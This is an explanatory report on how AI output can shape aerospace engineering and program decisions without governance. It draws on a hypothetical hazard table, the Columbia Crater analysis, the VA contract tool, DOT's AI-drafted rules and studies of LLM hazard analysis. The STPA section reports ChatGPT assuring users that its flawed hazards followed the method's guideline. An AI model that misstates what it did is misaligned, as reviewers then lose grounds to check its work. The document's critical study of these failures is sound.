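# Ungoverned AI decisions in aerospace programs: how they fail and how governance is meant to prevent it

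## How AI output becomes an engineering or program decision

Aerospace programs design, build, certify and operate aircraft, rockets and spacecraft. Long before anything flies, engineers and managers make and document thousands of decisions, such as what load a bracket must carry, which failures to guard against and whether a test result is good enough. Engineers now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft some of the requirements, code, designs and test plans, and managers use it for some schedules and risk assessments. Many of the newer tools are large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that generate text, code or structured data in reply to a request. An AI-produced artifact is any work product that an AI system drafts or generates.

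The artifact starts to matter when somebody acts on it. An *ungoverned AI decision* is an engineering or program decision shaped by AI output that lacks one or more of these:

- a declared use: someone has stated in advance what the artifact is for and how much will rest on it;
- an adequate check: one that could find the errors that would matter;
- an authorized decision-maker: a named person with the authority to accept the artifact for that use;
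- a record of what produced the artifact, who accepted it and why;
- a fallback: the declared course of action if the program does not accept the artifact.

### The three uses of AI in aerospace

The Aerospace Industries Association's *AI Flight Plan* (2025), written by experts from the US trade group's member companies, divides the industry's AI into three uses: running the business, helping to design and develop systems, and working as part of the products, software and services that companies deliver. In GovCIO's *NASA Transforms Agency Culture to Harness AI for Next-Generation Space Missions*, Krista Kinnard, NASA's deputy chief AI officer, says program managers use AI to optimize complex schedules and engineers use "text-to-structure" tools to design stronger spacecraft components.

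The focus here is AI used in business operations and design work. AI that flies inside the vehicle is included only where the same rules cover both. The association applies its guidance to internal tools as well as products. This makes sense because an engineer may rely on an AI-drafted analysis to choose a valve that goes into the product.

### A hazard table from request to launch

A hypothetical company developing the upper stage of a rocket needs a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm and for what would prevent each. The result is usually a table in which each row lists a hazard, its causes, the worst outcome, the control that should prevent it and the evidence that the control works. The table is safety-critical, meaning that an error in it could cause death, serious injury or loss of the vehicle.

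Suppose that three weeks before a design review, an engineer pastes a description of the stage's pressurization system into an LLM and asks for a hazard table. The draft could be a list of ideas for the safety team to compare with its own, or it could be the deliverable. If nobody has declared which, nobody can say how much checking it needs, and any decision that follows is already ungoverned. The Aerospace Industries Association recommends that companies keep a catalog of their AI uses, with each one's intended function, criticality and data sources. The team should also agree on a fallback when it makes the request, such as reserving a week for two safety engineers to do the analysis by hand. Without a fallback, a team that discovers two days before the review that the draft is poor may use it anyway because it has no alternative.

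The model returns a table of forty rows. One row covers a regulator that sticks open and overpressurizes the liquid-oxygen tank, and it lists a relief valve as the control. Ice in the valve's vent line would make that control ineffective, but no row covers it because the engineer's description left out the vent line. If she closes the chat window and keeps only the table, nobody will be able to trace the gap to her description later, and the decision will lack a record however good the forty rows are.

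Engineers then review the draft through verification and validation. Verification means checking that a product meets its stated requirements, such as whether every row has a severity rating and every control corresponds to a real part. Validation means checking that the product, or the requirements themselves, serve the real need, which here includes whether the table covers the ways this stage could kill someone. The draft passes verification but fails validation. A reviewer who checks only the form of the rows has not checked it adequately.

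*AI for Aerospace* (2026), by the UK's Aerospace Technology Institute and the consultancy Capgemini, explains why this kind of error is hard to rule out. Many modern AI models are probabilistic, which makes them "mostly right, most of the time", and their output can be convincing without reliably representing the physics. How much that matters depends on how easily someone can test the result. The institute describes CAM Assist, software from the UK company CloudNC that writes programs for machine tools. In early trials on a real part from the manufacturer GKN Aerospace, it generated a program in half the usual time and met the required quality. Engineers can test such a program by cutting the part and measuring it. The institute also wants users to resist the urge to override such output when its approach differs from their own. That is defensible when a mistake would show up as a ruined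 piece of metal, but it would be bad advice for a hazard table, where a missing row may go unnoticed until the tank bursts.

After review, the table enters the baseline, the approved version of a design or document that everyone works from and that only a formal change can alter. Other people then build on the table, so test engineers write a test for the relief valve but not for ice. Someone with authority has to accept the table at this step. If the engineer just uploads it and the document system marks it as current, the program has a new baseline that no one decided on. In a podcast from NASA (2026), Kevin Murphy, the agency's acting chief data and AI officer, reminded staff that they are accountable for the outcomes of their work and said that AI does not make decisions for the agency "at this time". That general accountability is necessary, but it does not establish who may approve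 this table.

The last step is a life-cycle review, a formal program milestone at which officials examine evidence before work may proceed. The final review for a rocket leads to a launch decision. The comparable endpoint for an airliner is a regulator's decision to certify the design. The officials have no time to reread forty rows, so they see an accurate summary: forty hazards, forty controls, all verified.

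AI may well have prepared that summary too. For Artemis II, the mission that carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, NASA built an AI agent called "Holy Grail". According to FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI*, it searched ten domains of data for the safety and mission assurance office and helped prepare risk-based recommendations on whether the mission was ready to fly. Troy LeBlanc, chief information officer of NASA's Johnson Space Center, stressed that the tool "doesn't actually answer a go or no-go question". The Aerospace Industries Association suggests companies might bar AI from making that decision. People still made the decision, but a summary draws its readers' attention to some of the evidence and away from the rest. In the invented program, a similar agent would report forty hazards as closed, exactly as the baseline records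 them.

### Partly governed decisions

Few real cases will lack all five elements. Suppose the company had declared the hazard table a draft for the safety team, saved the input and the model version, and had its chief engineer sign the result. That covers three elements, but the decision to approve the table is still ungoverned because the check covered only the form of the rows and no one planned a fallback. Even so, it is much better than a decision with none of the elements. If ice blocks a vent line during a ground test, investigators can go back to the saved input, see what was missing, and look for the same gap in other tables. For anyone trying to repair a process, knowing which element is missing is more useful than knowing whether the decision counts as ungoverned.

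Calling a decision ungoverned doesn't mean it was wrong, since an engineer can skip all five controls and still get a correct table. Following the controls doesn't guarantee a right decision either, because a program can still overlook a hazard such as ice.

The words "shaped by" set a deliberately low bar. US federal agencies reserve their strictest AI rules for "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, objected to that wording in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She argued that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision-making process. The hazard table example supports her objection. The LLM's omission gets past a reviewer,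 a chief engineer and a launch board, even though the LLM is arguably not the principal basis for any decision along the way.

Holy Grail is an example of how little an outsider can usually establish. NASA has publicly described the tool's purpose and said people made the readiness decision. In the remarks FedScoop reported, LeBlanc did not describe how his team checked the summaries or what it would have done without them. FedScoop also searched NASA's public inventory of AI uses and found no entry named "Holy Grail" or "Luna", the platform it runs on. An entry may exist under another name, and NASA may hold thorough internal records. Only two of the five elements can be established from the public evidence.

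### How much AI is in use

NASA's inventory of its AI uses is the best public measure of AI use in an aerospace organization. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires federal agencies, with limited exceptions, to list their AI uses every year. NASA reported 18 uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025, mostly because it changed what it counted. A NASA spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed in any major way and that the new list included research and development projects that the old one had left out.

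Other counts are similar. Murphy's slide presentation, *AI for NASA Science*, gave 427. In the NASA podcast, recorded in May 2026, he mentioned more than 600 examples of "prototype activities" among the uses staff had submitted. He did not explain the difference. Agencies may generally leave basic and applied research out of the inventory unless it aims at an application for their own use, which could explain part of the difference.

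Most of these uses are not operational. After NASA updated the inventory on May 14, 2026, FedScoop reported that the "overwhelming majority" of the 400-plus entries were in a pre-deployment or pilot phase. Dooren likewise said that most of the agency's AI systems remain in research or discovery because of the strict safety standards for human spaceflight. Neither said how many were operational. NASA's *AI Inventory* page describes many of the activities in the agency's 2026 submission as still in formulation or development.

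Exact figures do exist for the federal government as a whole. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's data file, has 3,611 uses at 41 agencies:

| Stage, all federal agencies, 2025 | Uses | Share of uses with a known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 45% |
| Pilot | 440 | 13% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 32% |
| Retired | 314 | 10% |
| No stage given | 338 | – |

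Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) similarly found that nearly 60% of uses were in the pilot or pre-deployment stage. FedScoop describes NASA as having a larger share of unfinished projects than the government as a whole.

These numbers are a poor measure of how many engineering decisions AI has touched. Agencies report on themselves, and Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to report. Much of NASA's AI work is science, such as finding planets around other stars. The inventory counts uses, and one use might cover a single experiment or ten thousand documents. OMB has agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, so an engineer who asks an office chatbot for a hazard table may add nothing to the count. Computing volume gives a different impression. LeBlanc said that NASA's Luna platform processed about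 19 billion tokens, the small units of text that an LLM handles, in six weeks around the Artemis II launch.

In a September note to staff, published in *Treating Data and Software as Strategic Assets and Accelerating AI* (Cowing, 2026), NASA Deputy Administrator Matt Anderson complained that pilot projects of proven value stall before they reach the mission. His new directive creates a governance board that he chairs and has every NASA center appoint a senior official for data and AI. Murphy said in MeriTalk's *NASA Moves to Treat Data, Software as Strategic Assets for AI* that NASA is considering AI agents for project management and configuration control, and that how to govern such agents is "still a to be solved question". Configuration control means deciding on and recording changes to the baseline, so an agent there would work at the step where the invented hazard table became official.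 *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) reports that a presidential order to rename AI "super intelligence" is reshaping the agency's communications and digital systems, so readers looking for NASA's recent papers may need a different search term.

The federal inventory does not cover private manufacturers, and the evidence about them consists mostly of case studies. The Aerospace Technology Institute calls adoption in the sector uneven and finds that many manufacturers have yet to explore what AI could do for them. Its examples range from funded research to tools in daily use. In one of the more striking examples, a model from the UK company BeyondMath simulated the airflow in an automotive test case in 1.5 minutes. A conventional simulation took 24 hours on a 720-core computer, and the results agreed to within 2%. BeyondMath is only now bringing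 the method to aerospace. Engineers use it to screen many designs quickly, then run conventional simulations on the ones they select. This is a sensible check on the selected designs, but it does not catch good designs that the model wrongly ruled out. Capgemini, which co-wrote the paper containing these examples, sells AI services, so its success stories are weak evidence of what is typical.

### Failures and controls

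The invented hazard table could go wrong in five ways, and aerospace organizations have a control meant to limit each.

| Kind of failure | In the hazard table | Control meant to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete output | No row covers ice in the vent line | An acceptance gate, a rule that decides whether an AI-produced artifact may be the deliverable; or tool qualification, the formal process that lets a program rely on a tool's output without checking it in full |
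| Ineffective review | The reviewer reads forty sound rows and never looks for a forty-first | Review methods that counter automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without checking independently |
| Unauthorized use | A draft for brainstorming ends up in the baseline | A declared role for AI in each task and a named person who may accept its output |
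| Lost record | Nobody can find the input that left out the vent line | A provenance record of the model, version, input, data and approver; and traceability, the recorded links from a requirement, design element, test or decision to its sources and consequences |
| Safeguards that fail together (common-cause failure) | The table, the test plan and the readiness summary all rest on the same incomplete description | Checks that draw on separate sources; and technical authority, engineering or safety officials who can block a program's decision and do not report to its manager |

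## Cases in which unchecked computer output shaped decisions

One of the fullest public accounts of a computer result being miscommunicated to aerospace decision-makers concerns the space shuttle Columbia. About 81 seconds after launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank struck the left wing. During the flight, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing its seven astronauts. Crater was an equation and used no AI, but its result reached managers in much the same way as the invented hazard table.

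### Crater and the loss of Columbia

Crater predicted how deep a piece of debris would penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers developed the original equation in 1966 for strikes by tiny meteoroids and adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^{*})^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

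Here *p* is the depth of penetration. *L*, *d* and *ρ*<sub>P</sub> are the projectile's length, diameter and density. *V* is its speed at right angles to the tile, and *V*\* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. *S*<sub>T</sub> and *ρ*<sub>T</sub> are the tile's strength and density, and 0.0195 is an empirical constant. Doubling both the projectile's length and diameter doubles the predicted depth.

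The Crater equation returns a penetration depth for a projectile of any size, but engineers had compared it only with tests on projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches because they did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle. Within those limits, Crater predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers called it "conservative". They normally used it around launch to judge whether small debris, usually ice, was a threat, and no one had used it during a flight before.

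| Quantity | Range behind the model | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |

The volume in the table is the board's best estimate, 400 times that of the largest test piece. The engineers' largest estimate at the time, 20 by 16 by 6 inches, was 640 times the test piece's volume. Density, speed and proportions were all within range, so anyone who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

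The engineer who ran the model had Boeing's certification and formal training, but he had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about applying it to this foam. Boeing had just moved responsibility for Crater from Huntington Beach, California, to Houston, and the engineer did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminum airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overpredicted damage in the tests and because its equation ignored the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The tiles did have this layer, but the overprediction was a pattern seen with very small projectiles, and the engineers applied it to a projectile hundreds of times larger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that Crater's precision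 is unknown outside its validated limits. The error could have gone in either direction, so the engineers had no good basis for assuming that the model was still overestimating damage.

Crater's prediction was about tiles, but the foam did its critical damage to the wing's leading edge, according to the board's findings, republished by Spaceflight Now. The leading edge consisted of panels made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. For these panels the engineers used a similar algorithm, calibrated in 1984 with small ice projectiles. It indicated that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel, and one of the team's debris scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would survive. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

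On January 24 the engineers briefed Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the flight's engineering support group, and many of their colleagues. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that it was far larger than anything in Crater's test data. Their slide on the subject was less clear. Its title was "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and the comparison of the foam's volume, 1,920 cubic inches, with the 3 cubic inches used in tests came at the bottom. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose analysis the board published, suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

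An hour later McCormack summarized the 40-minute briefing for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris's size, angle and point of impact, but he described Crater as the engineers' "official evaluation tool" and left out how far beyond its test data they had used it. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, and he said it did. Nobody asked a technical question. By 8:59 that morning, two hours after the engineers began their briefing, someone had logged as the "bottom line" that there appeared to be no safety-of-flight issue. The meeting's official minutes did not mention the debris strike.

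Pictures of the wing in orbit would have been a better check. The engineers wanted them, and two shuttle managers had asked the military about taking some. NASA withdrew that request within 90 minutes, after Ham looked for an official "requirement" for the pictures and found none. The engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need", which they could not do without the pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had inverted the burden of proof by making engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of demanding proof that it was safe.

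This analysis used Crater outside its declared use. The program also lacked an adequate check, and the account given to decision-makers left out the most important limitation. The deaths are documented harm, but it is harder to say how much the analysis contributed to them. The foam had already hit the wing, so a correct analysis would have helped only if NASA could then have repaired the shuttle or rescued the crew.

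Columbia shows how an approved tool can end up in use beyond its tested range, and how the warnings can drop out as the result moves up an organization. It cannot show how often AI is wrong or what kinds of mistakes it makes. Crater always gave the same answer for the same inputs, and its limits fit in a short table. Engineers have no comparable table for an LLM that drafts hazard analyses. The human mistake also differed from automation bias. The engineers overrode the model's result rather than deferring to it, because of what they believed about the model, so telling them to be more skeptical of software would not have helped.

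### NASA's standard for models and simulations

NASA later wrote rules for this kind of problem. It issued an interim standard in 2006 and the first full one in 2008, then revised it in 2016 and in March 2024. The current version is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), numbered NASA-STD-7009B. A companion handbook from NASA (2026) gives guidance on complying with it.

The standard has 43 requirements, many of which require programs to keep records. Programs must record how much influence a model has on a decision and how serious the consequences could be. They must also set criteria for accepting the model and keep a list of its known defects.

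The requirements most relevant to Columbia work in sequence:

1. The developers record the model's permissible uses and its domain of validation, the conditions in which its results are known to be acceptably close to reality.
2. Anyone who wants to use the model records the proposed use and compares it with the permissible ones.
3. If the use falls outside those limits, the team must attach a warning to the model and its results. The warning has to give the type of limit exceeded, by how much, and what this does to the results.
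4. People who report the results to decision-makers must pass on explicit warnings about any such problem. They must also give an estimate of the uncertainty, or state clearly that they have none.

If this standard had applied in 2003, Ham should have received a warning that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests and three times the maximum diameter. An accurate entry for the effect on the results would have been "unknown". Ham could still have decided that there was no safety-of-flight issue, but she would have had to do so knowing that the effect was unknown.

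The standard is weaker than it may sound, however. It allows teams to use a model outside its limits as long as they attach the warning. It also sets no minimum level of quality for a model or its results, and requires "merely that the levels be determined and reported". NASA highly recommends the standard for models that support critical decisions, but it binds a program only if the program's own directives say so. Programs can also change the requirements with the approval of NASA's technical authority. The most important fact about Crater was already on a slide in 2003, and although a rule can make that fact more prominent, it cannot make a manager weigh it properly.

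This approach should work fairly well for an AI model that predicts airflow, such as BeyondMath's, because engineers can list the shapes and speeds they have tested. A domain of validation is much harder to define for an LLM that has to find every way a rocket stage could fail. A team could still record the intended use, the input and any known defects, and tell the review board that it has no estimate of how many hazards the model missed. For the invented hazard table, telling the board this might have been more useful than a summary with forty closed rows.

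### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

A case outside aerospace shows similar problems with an LLM. In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for US military veterans, had tens of thousands of contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, worked on the VA review for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. ProPublica (2025), which obtained his code, reported that he finished the first version of an AI tool for the review on his second day and used AI to write some of it.

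The tool used an LLM to process each contract in two passes. The first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, and the second classified the contract as "munchable" or not. "Munchable" was Lavingia's word for a contract the department could cancel. In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the department already had under contract.

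In the first pass, the model wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had an outdated version of the contract, and in others it picked an irrelevant number off the page. The correct values were available in public databases such as USASpending. Anyone who glanced down the column should have suspected an error, because a thousand unrelated contracts are very unlikely to have the same value.

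Errors in the second pass were harder to spot. Lavingia had told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but he gave it no information about how the department works or which contracts federal law requires. The model flagged internet service for the department's offices and a contract for which it had marked every field "not found". For the second, the explanation in its output was a lack of evidence of essential medical work and an assumption that the contract was for administrative or related support. The contract actually covered preventive maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as "critical safety devices".

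Here too the burden of proof was reversed, because the model recommended cancelling contracts when it had no information about them. ProPublica found that the only clarifications to the prompt based on past errors dealt with cases in which the tool had flagged too few contracts, which may have made it more likely to flag too many. Lavingia recalled that one of these clarifications probably came from a colleague's complaint that the tool was not aggressive enough.

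Lavingia told ProPublica that he gave the list to department employees, that they corrected the wrong values, and that nobody canceled a contract "without human review". He also said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and follow its output. Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review each decision several times before canceling or reducing a contract.

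Human review can vary in thoroughness, though. Department staff told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, some employees had to justify keeping a contract in no more than 255 characters, and one recalled having only a few hours to do it. Those conditions may not have applied to the AI's list, but they are a reason to ask what information its reviewers had and how much time they were given.

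The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that the department had canceled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research, and another for analyzing blood samples for a research project. The tool's part in these cancellations is not documented, and officials might have chosen the same contracts without it. ProPublica did not link the tool to any patient injury.

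ProPublica reported that the department said it had canceled nearly 600 contracts, while Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655. It also reported that two senators wrote that a list the department provided in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". The process most clearly lacked a decision-maker whom staff could identify and a record of why each contract ended. Without these, nobody outside the department can judge whether its check was adequate.

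### AI-drafted transportation rules

The second government case involves the US Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of aircraft safety. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to write regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's LLM. A staff member briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft an FAA rule, which was unpublished at the time.

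The department had demonstrated the idea to more than 100 employees in December 2025. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, entered some keywords and got back a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a planned rule. Its form could make it pass for a finished product, but one employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text that would become law.

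Speed was a large part of the appeal. "We don't need the perfect rule on XYZ," said Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, according to meeting notes. "We want good enough." He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days, and said it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini.

"Good enough" can be a reasonable standard if someone has defined it. An acceptance gate defines it by setting in advance what a draft must contain and which errors would rule it out. Zerzan's reported remarks include a time limit but no such criteria. The presenter expected staff to catch the model's mistakes, which one employee took to mean that their job would be "to proofread this machine product". Proofreading would probably catch an invented citation, but it is less likely to catch a missing exception for an unusual type of aircraft,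 because nothing on the page would look wrong.

The department also had fewer people to do the checking, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Trump returned to office. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. Some outside researchers were more open to it and thought AI could save rule writers time as a kind of research assistant, with plenty of supervision and transparency. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try the tools but with a lot of skepticism.

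Neither the department nor Zerzan responded to ProPublica's requests for comment, so the account rests on internal records and interviews with staff, most of them anonymous. The scale of the plan is also in some doubt, because two senior technology officials in the administration were skeptical of the department's claim to be leading the way, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

The later debate has been mostly about law. Federal agencies must base their rules on reasoned decision-making, and courts can overturn rules that fail this test. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) criticized the idea of handing so much of this work to an LLM. By the summer, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) described mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain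 and defend. Former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with AI, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

This makes a remark reported from the December demonstration more worrying. According to a staff member, the presenter called most of what goes into the preambles of the department's rules "word salad". The preamble is where an agency explains its reasons for a rule and responds to objections. If an LLM writes a plausible explanation after officials have made up their minds, the public record will contain reasons that nobody relied on. An engineering program would have the same problem if it asked an LLM to write the rationale for a design after the design was final.

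These accounts describe risks, and none includes an injury or a court defeat caused by an AI-drafted rule. The reported plan lacked a stated test for accepting a draft and was vague about how staff would check one. Because many aviation manufacturers follow the same rules, an error in a certification rule could affect every design that relies on it, while an error in one company's hazard table affects one vehicle. However, agencies normally publish proposed rules for comment, which would give manufacturers, pilots and engineers a chance to find the mistake, and few internal engineering documents get that much outside scrutiny.

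### Aerospace accidents

No public investigation is known to have traced an aircraft or spacecraft accident to ungoverned AI engineering work. Software played a part in well-known losses such as Mars Climate Orbiter and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but it was conventional software. The FAA draft is an aviation case, but it concerns a rule rather than a vehicle, and the only public evidence for it is one staff member's account.

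The lack of accidents has several possible explanations. Existing reviews may be catching the errors, or engineers may rarely use AI for safety-critical work. Most of the AI uses NASA has listed had not gone beyond a pilot as of May 2026. It may also be too early to tell, because a spacecraft can take years to get from its first requirements to launch, and an error in a hazard analysis may do no harm until specific conditions occur, such as a valve freezing. The longer such an error stays in the baseline, the more tests and parts engineers will have to recheck when they find it.

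Investigators might also fail to trace an accident to AI. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board could reconstruct how people had used Crater because it had their e-mails, slides, logs and meeting recordings. It needed these records because the official minutes left out the debris strike. If an AI drafts a hazard table that omits a hazard, and only the table survives, investigators will find the omission and an engineer's name, and may well conclude that the engineer forgot the hazard.

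## Errors in AI-produced engineering analysis

An AI-drafted hazard table can have different kinds of errors, and a check that finds one kind may be useless against another. The table may contain a false statement, leave something out, or include a true statement that does not apply to the rocket being analyzed. The table may also look fine while the model's description of how it did the work is wrong.

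### Four kinds of error

False content is the best-known type of error. *Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which even models tuned for a specialist field had hallucination rates of 15% to 25% on technical questions. The false answers included plausible references to regulations and aircraft limits that do not exist. In the hazard table, a similar error would be a relief valve that is not on the drawings. An engineer can catch that by checking the drawings, so false content is usually the easiest error to find, provided someone has time to check every row.

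The table omits a row about ice in the vent line. Nothing in the forty existing rows is wrong, so reading them more carefully doesn't reveal the omission. The reviewer needs something to compare the table with, such as a list made by engineers who have not seen the table.

Correct information or methods can also be used outside their valid range, as when engineers applied Crater to Columbia's foam. Information from an LLM may be valid only up to a certain date. Iyengar and colleagues point out that models lack information about recent airworthiness directives, the regulator's binding orders to correct unsafe conditions. A model could therefore quote an inspection interval that was right until last month. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, describes a similar problem in estimating how likely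 operators are to make mistakes. His list of predictable failures includes unsupported assumptions about the plant, which may be true of most plants but false of the one being analyzed.

A model's output can overstate what the model did. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method from MIT, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system. In a satellite example from MIT PSAS's *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), ChatGPT instead listed component failures, such as the onboard processing unit failing to execute commands. Its answer also included an assurance that the hazards followed the STPA guideline, so a reader who believed it would have had no reason to check them against the handbook.

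The software around a model can cause the same problem. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) built an LLM tool for STPA and then ran STPA on the tool. One hazard they found was a report being emailed while validation errors were still unresolved.

### Tests on hazard analysis

STPA has four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the system as a set of controllers and the commands they give. Third, they check each command for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe if it is missing, if it is given at all, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they write loss scenarios to explain how these actions could happen. The lists grow quickly, so engineers would understandably like help. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management,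 and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

Early results were mixed. Siddique reports in *The Competence Shadow* (2026) that about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote in a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues needed expert correction. Qi and colleagues tested ChatGPT on STPA in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) and, according to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, found the results unreliable without human intervention. In another early experiment, 64% of the answers contained useful information according to Siddique, while fewer than half were correct according to Raeisdanaei and colleagues. Both can be true, because a wrong answer may still alert an analyst to a gap in the system description.

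The most discouraging numbers come from the chemical industry. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines a system part by part and asks what would happen if a condition such as flow or pressure deviated from its intended value. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini with the same piping diagram and prompt. Each model had to produce the whole worksheet, which the researchers compared with one that experts had prepared.

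All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid in meaning. At those rates, a worksheet with 34 scenarios, Gemini's average, would contain 6 to 13 valid ones. Text can be very close to the right answer and still be wrong. For example, "Relief valve fails open, tank overpressurizes" differs by one word from "relief valve fails closed, tank overpressurizes", but only the second makes sense.

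The models' safeguards were also heavily biased toward procedures, so an analyst who adopted them might end up with an instruction to staff where a physical device would be better. Llama's worksheets cost about one cent each. Nearly all the expense of using such a worksheet would be in finding out which rows to keep. (Siddique credits this study to Qi, so readers may come across it under that name.)

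An overall score may also hide weak spots. Siddique summarizes a 2026 study by Dokas, *From hallucinations to hazards*, as finding that performance varied significantly between hazard categories. A team concerned about frozen valves would want to know how well a model analyzes that particular hazard. Synergen OG's *AI in HAZOP*, a vendor's blog post, describes the same study as arguing that standard LLM benchmarks don't measure what safety-critical work needs.

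Raeisdanaei and colleagues got much better results. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system, a list of losses and hazards, and some worked examples, then had it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the loss scenarios (98%) both correct and useful.

The 98% score overstates the quality of the analysis. Some of the hazards in the prompt came from other systems, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned those hazards. In one, a satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection, which is reasonable for a satellite but irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. The annotators still marked all 22 as correct and useful. Counting them as incorrect lowers the score to 27 out of 50, or 54%, which is much closer to the earlier results. The researchers note correctly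 that STPA allows a loss scenario to link to a hazard without a specific unsafe control action, but this doesn't make hazards from other systems relevant to the brakes.

The results on a narrower task are more convincing. The researchers had the model decide whether to link the hazard and loss in each of 75 pairs drawn from the STPA handbook. It found every link that the handbook's experts had marked. It also proposed some that they had not, and at least a few of these were right. For example, the experts had failed to link a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment".

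The researchers could count what the model missed on this task because they had all 75 pairs from the start. The percentages for generated lists don't measure omissions, so all 50 loss scenarios in a list could be correct even if the list left out a fatal one.

### Generating hazards from past incident reports

One way to limit fabrication is to base the model's output on real incidents. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues tried this in August 2026 with HaGen, a system described in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*. HaGen draws on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It is meant to find dangerous combinations of weather, equipment and human factors in flight operations, a different task from the failure analysis that manufacturers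 do for certification.

HaGen works as follows:

1. An analyst chooses an outcome, such as the crew declaring an emergency, and can add conditions such as clear skies on final approach.
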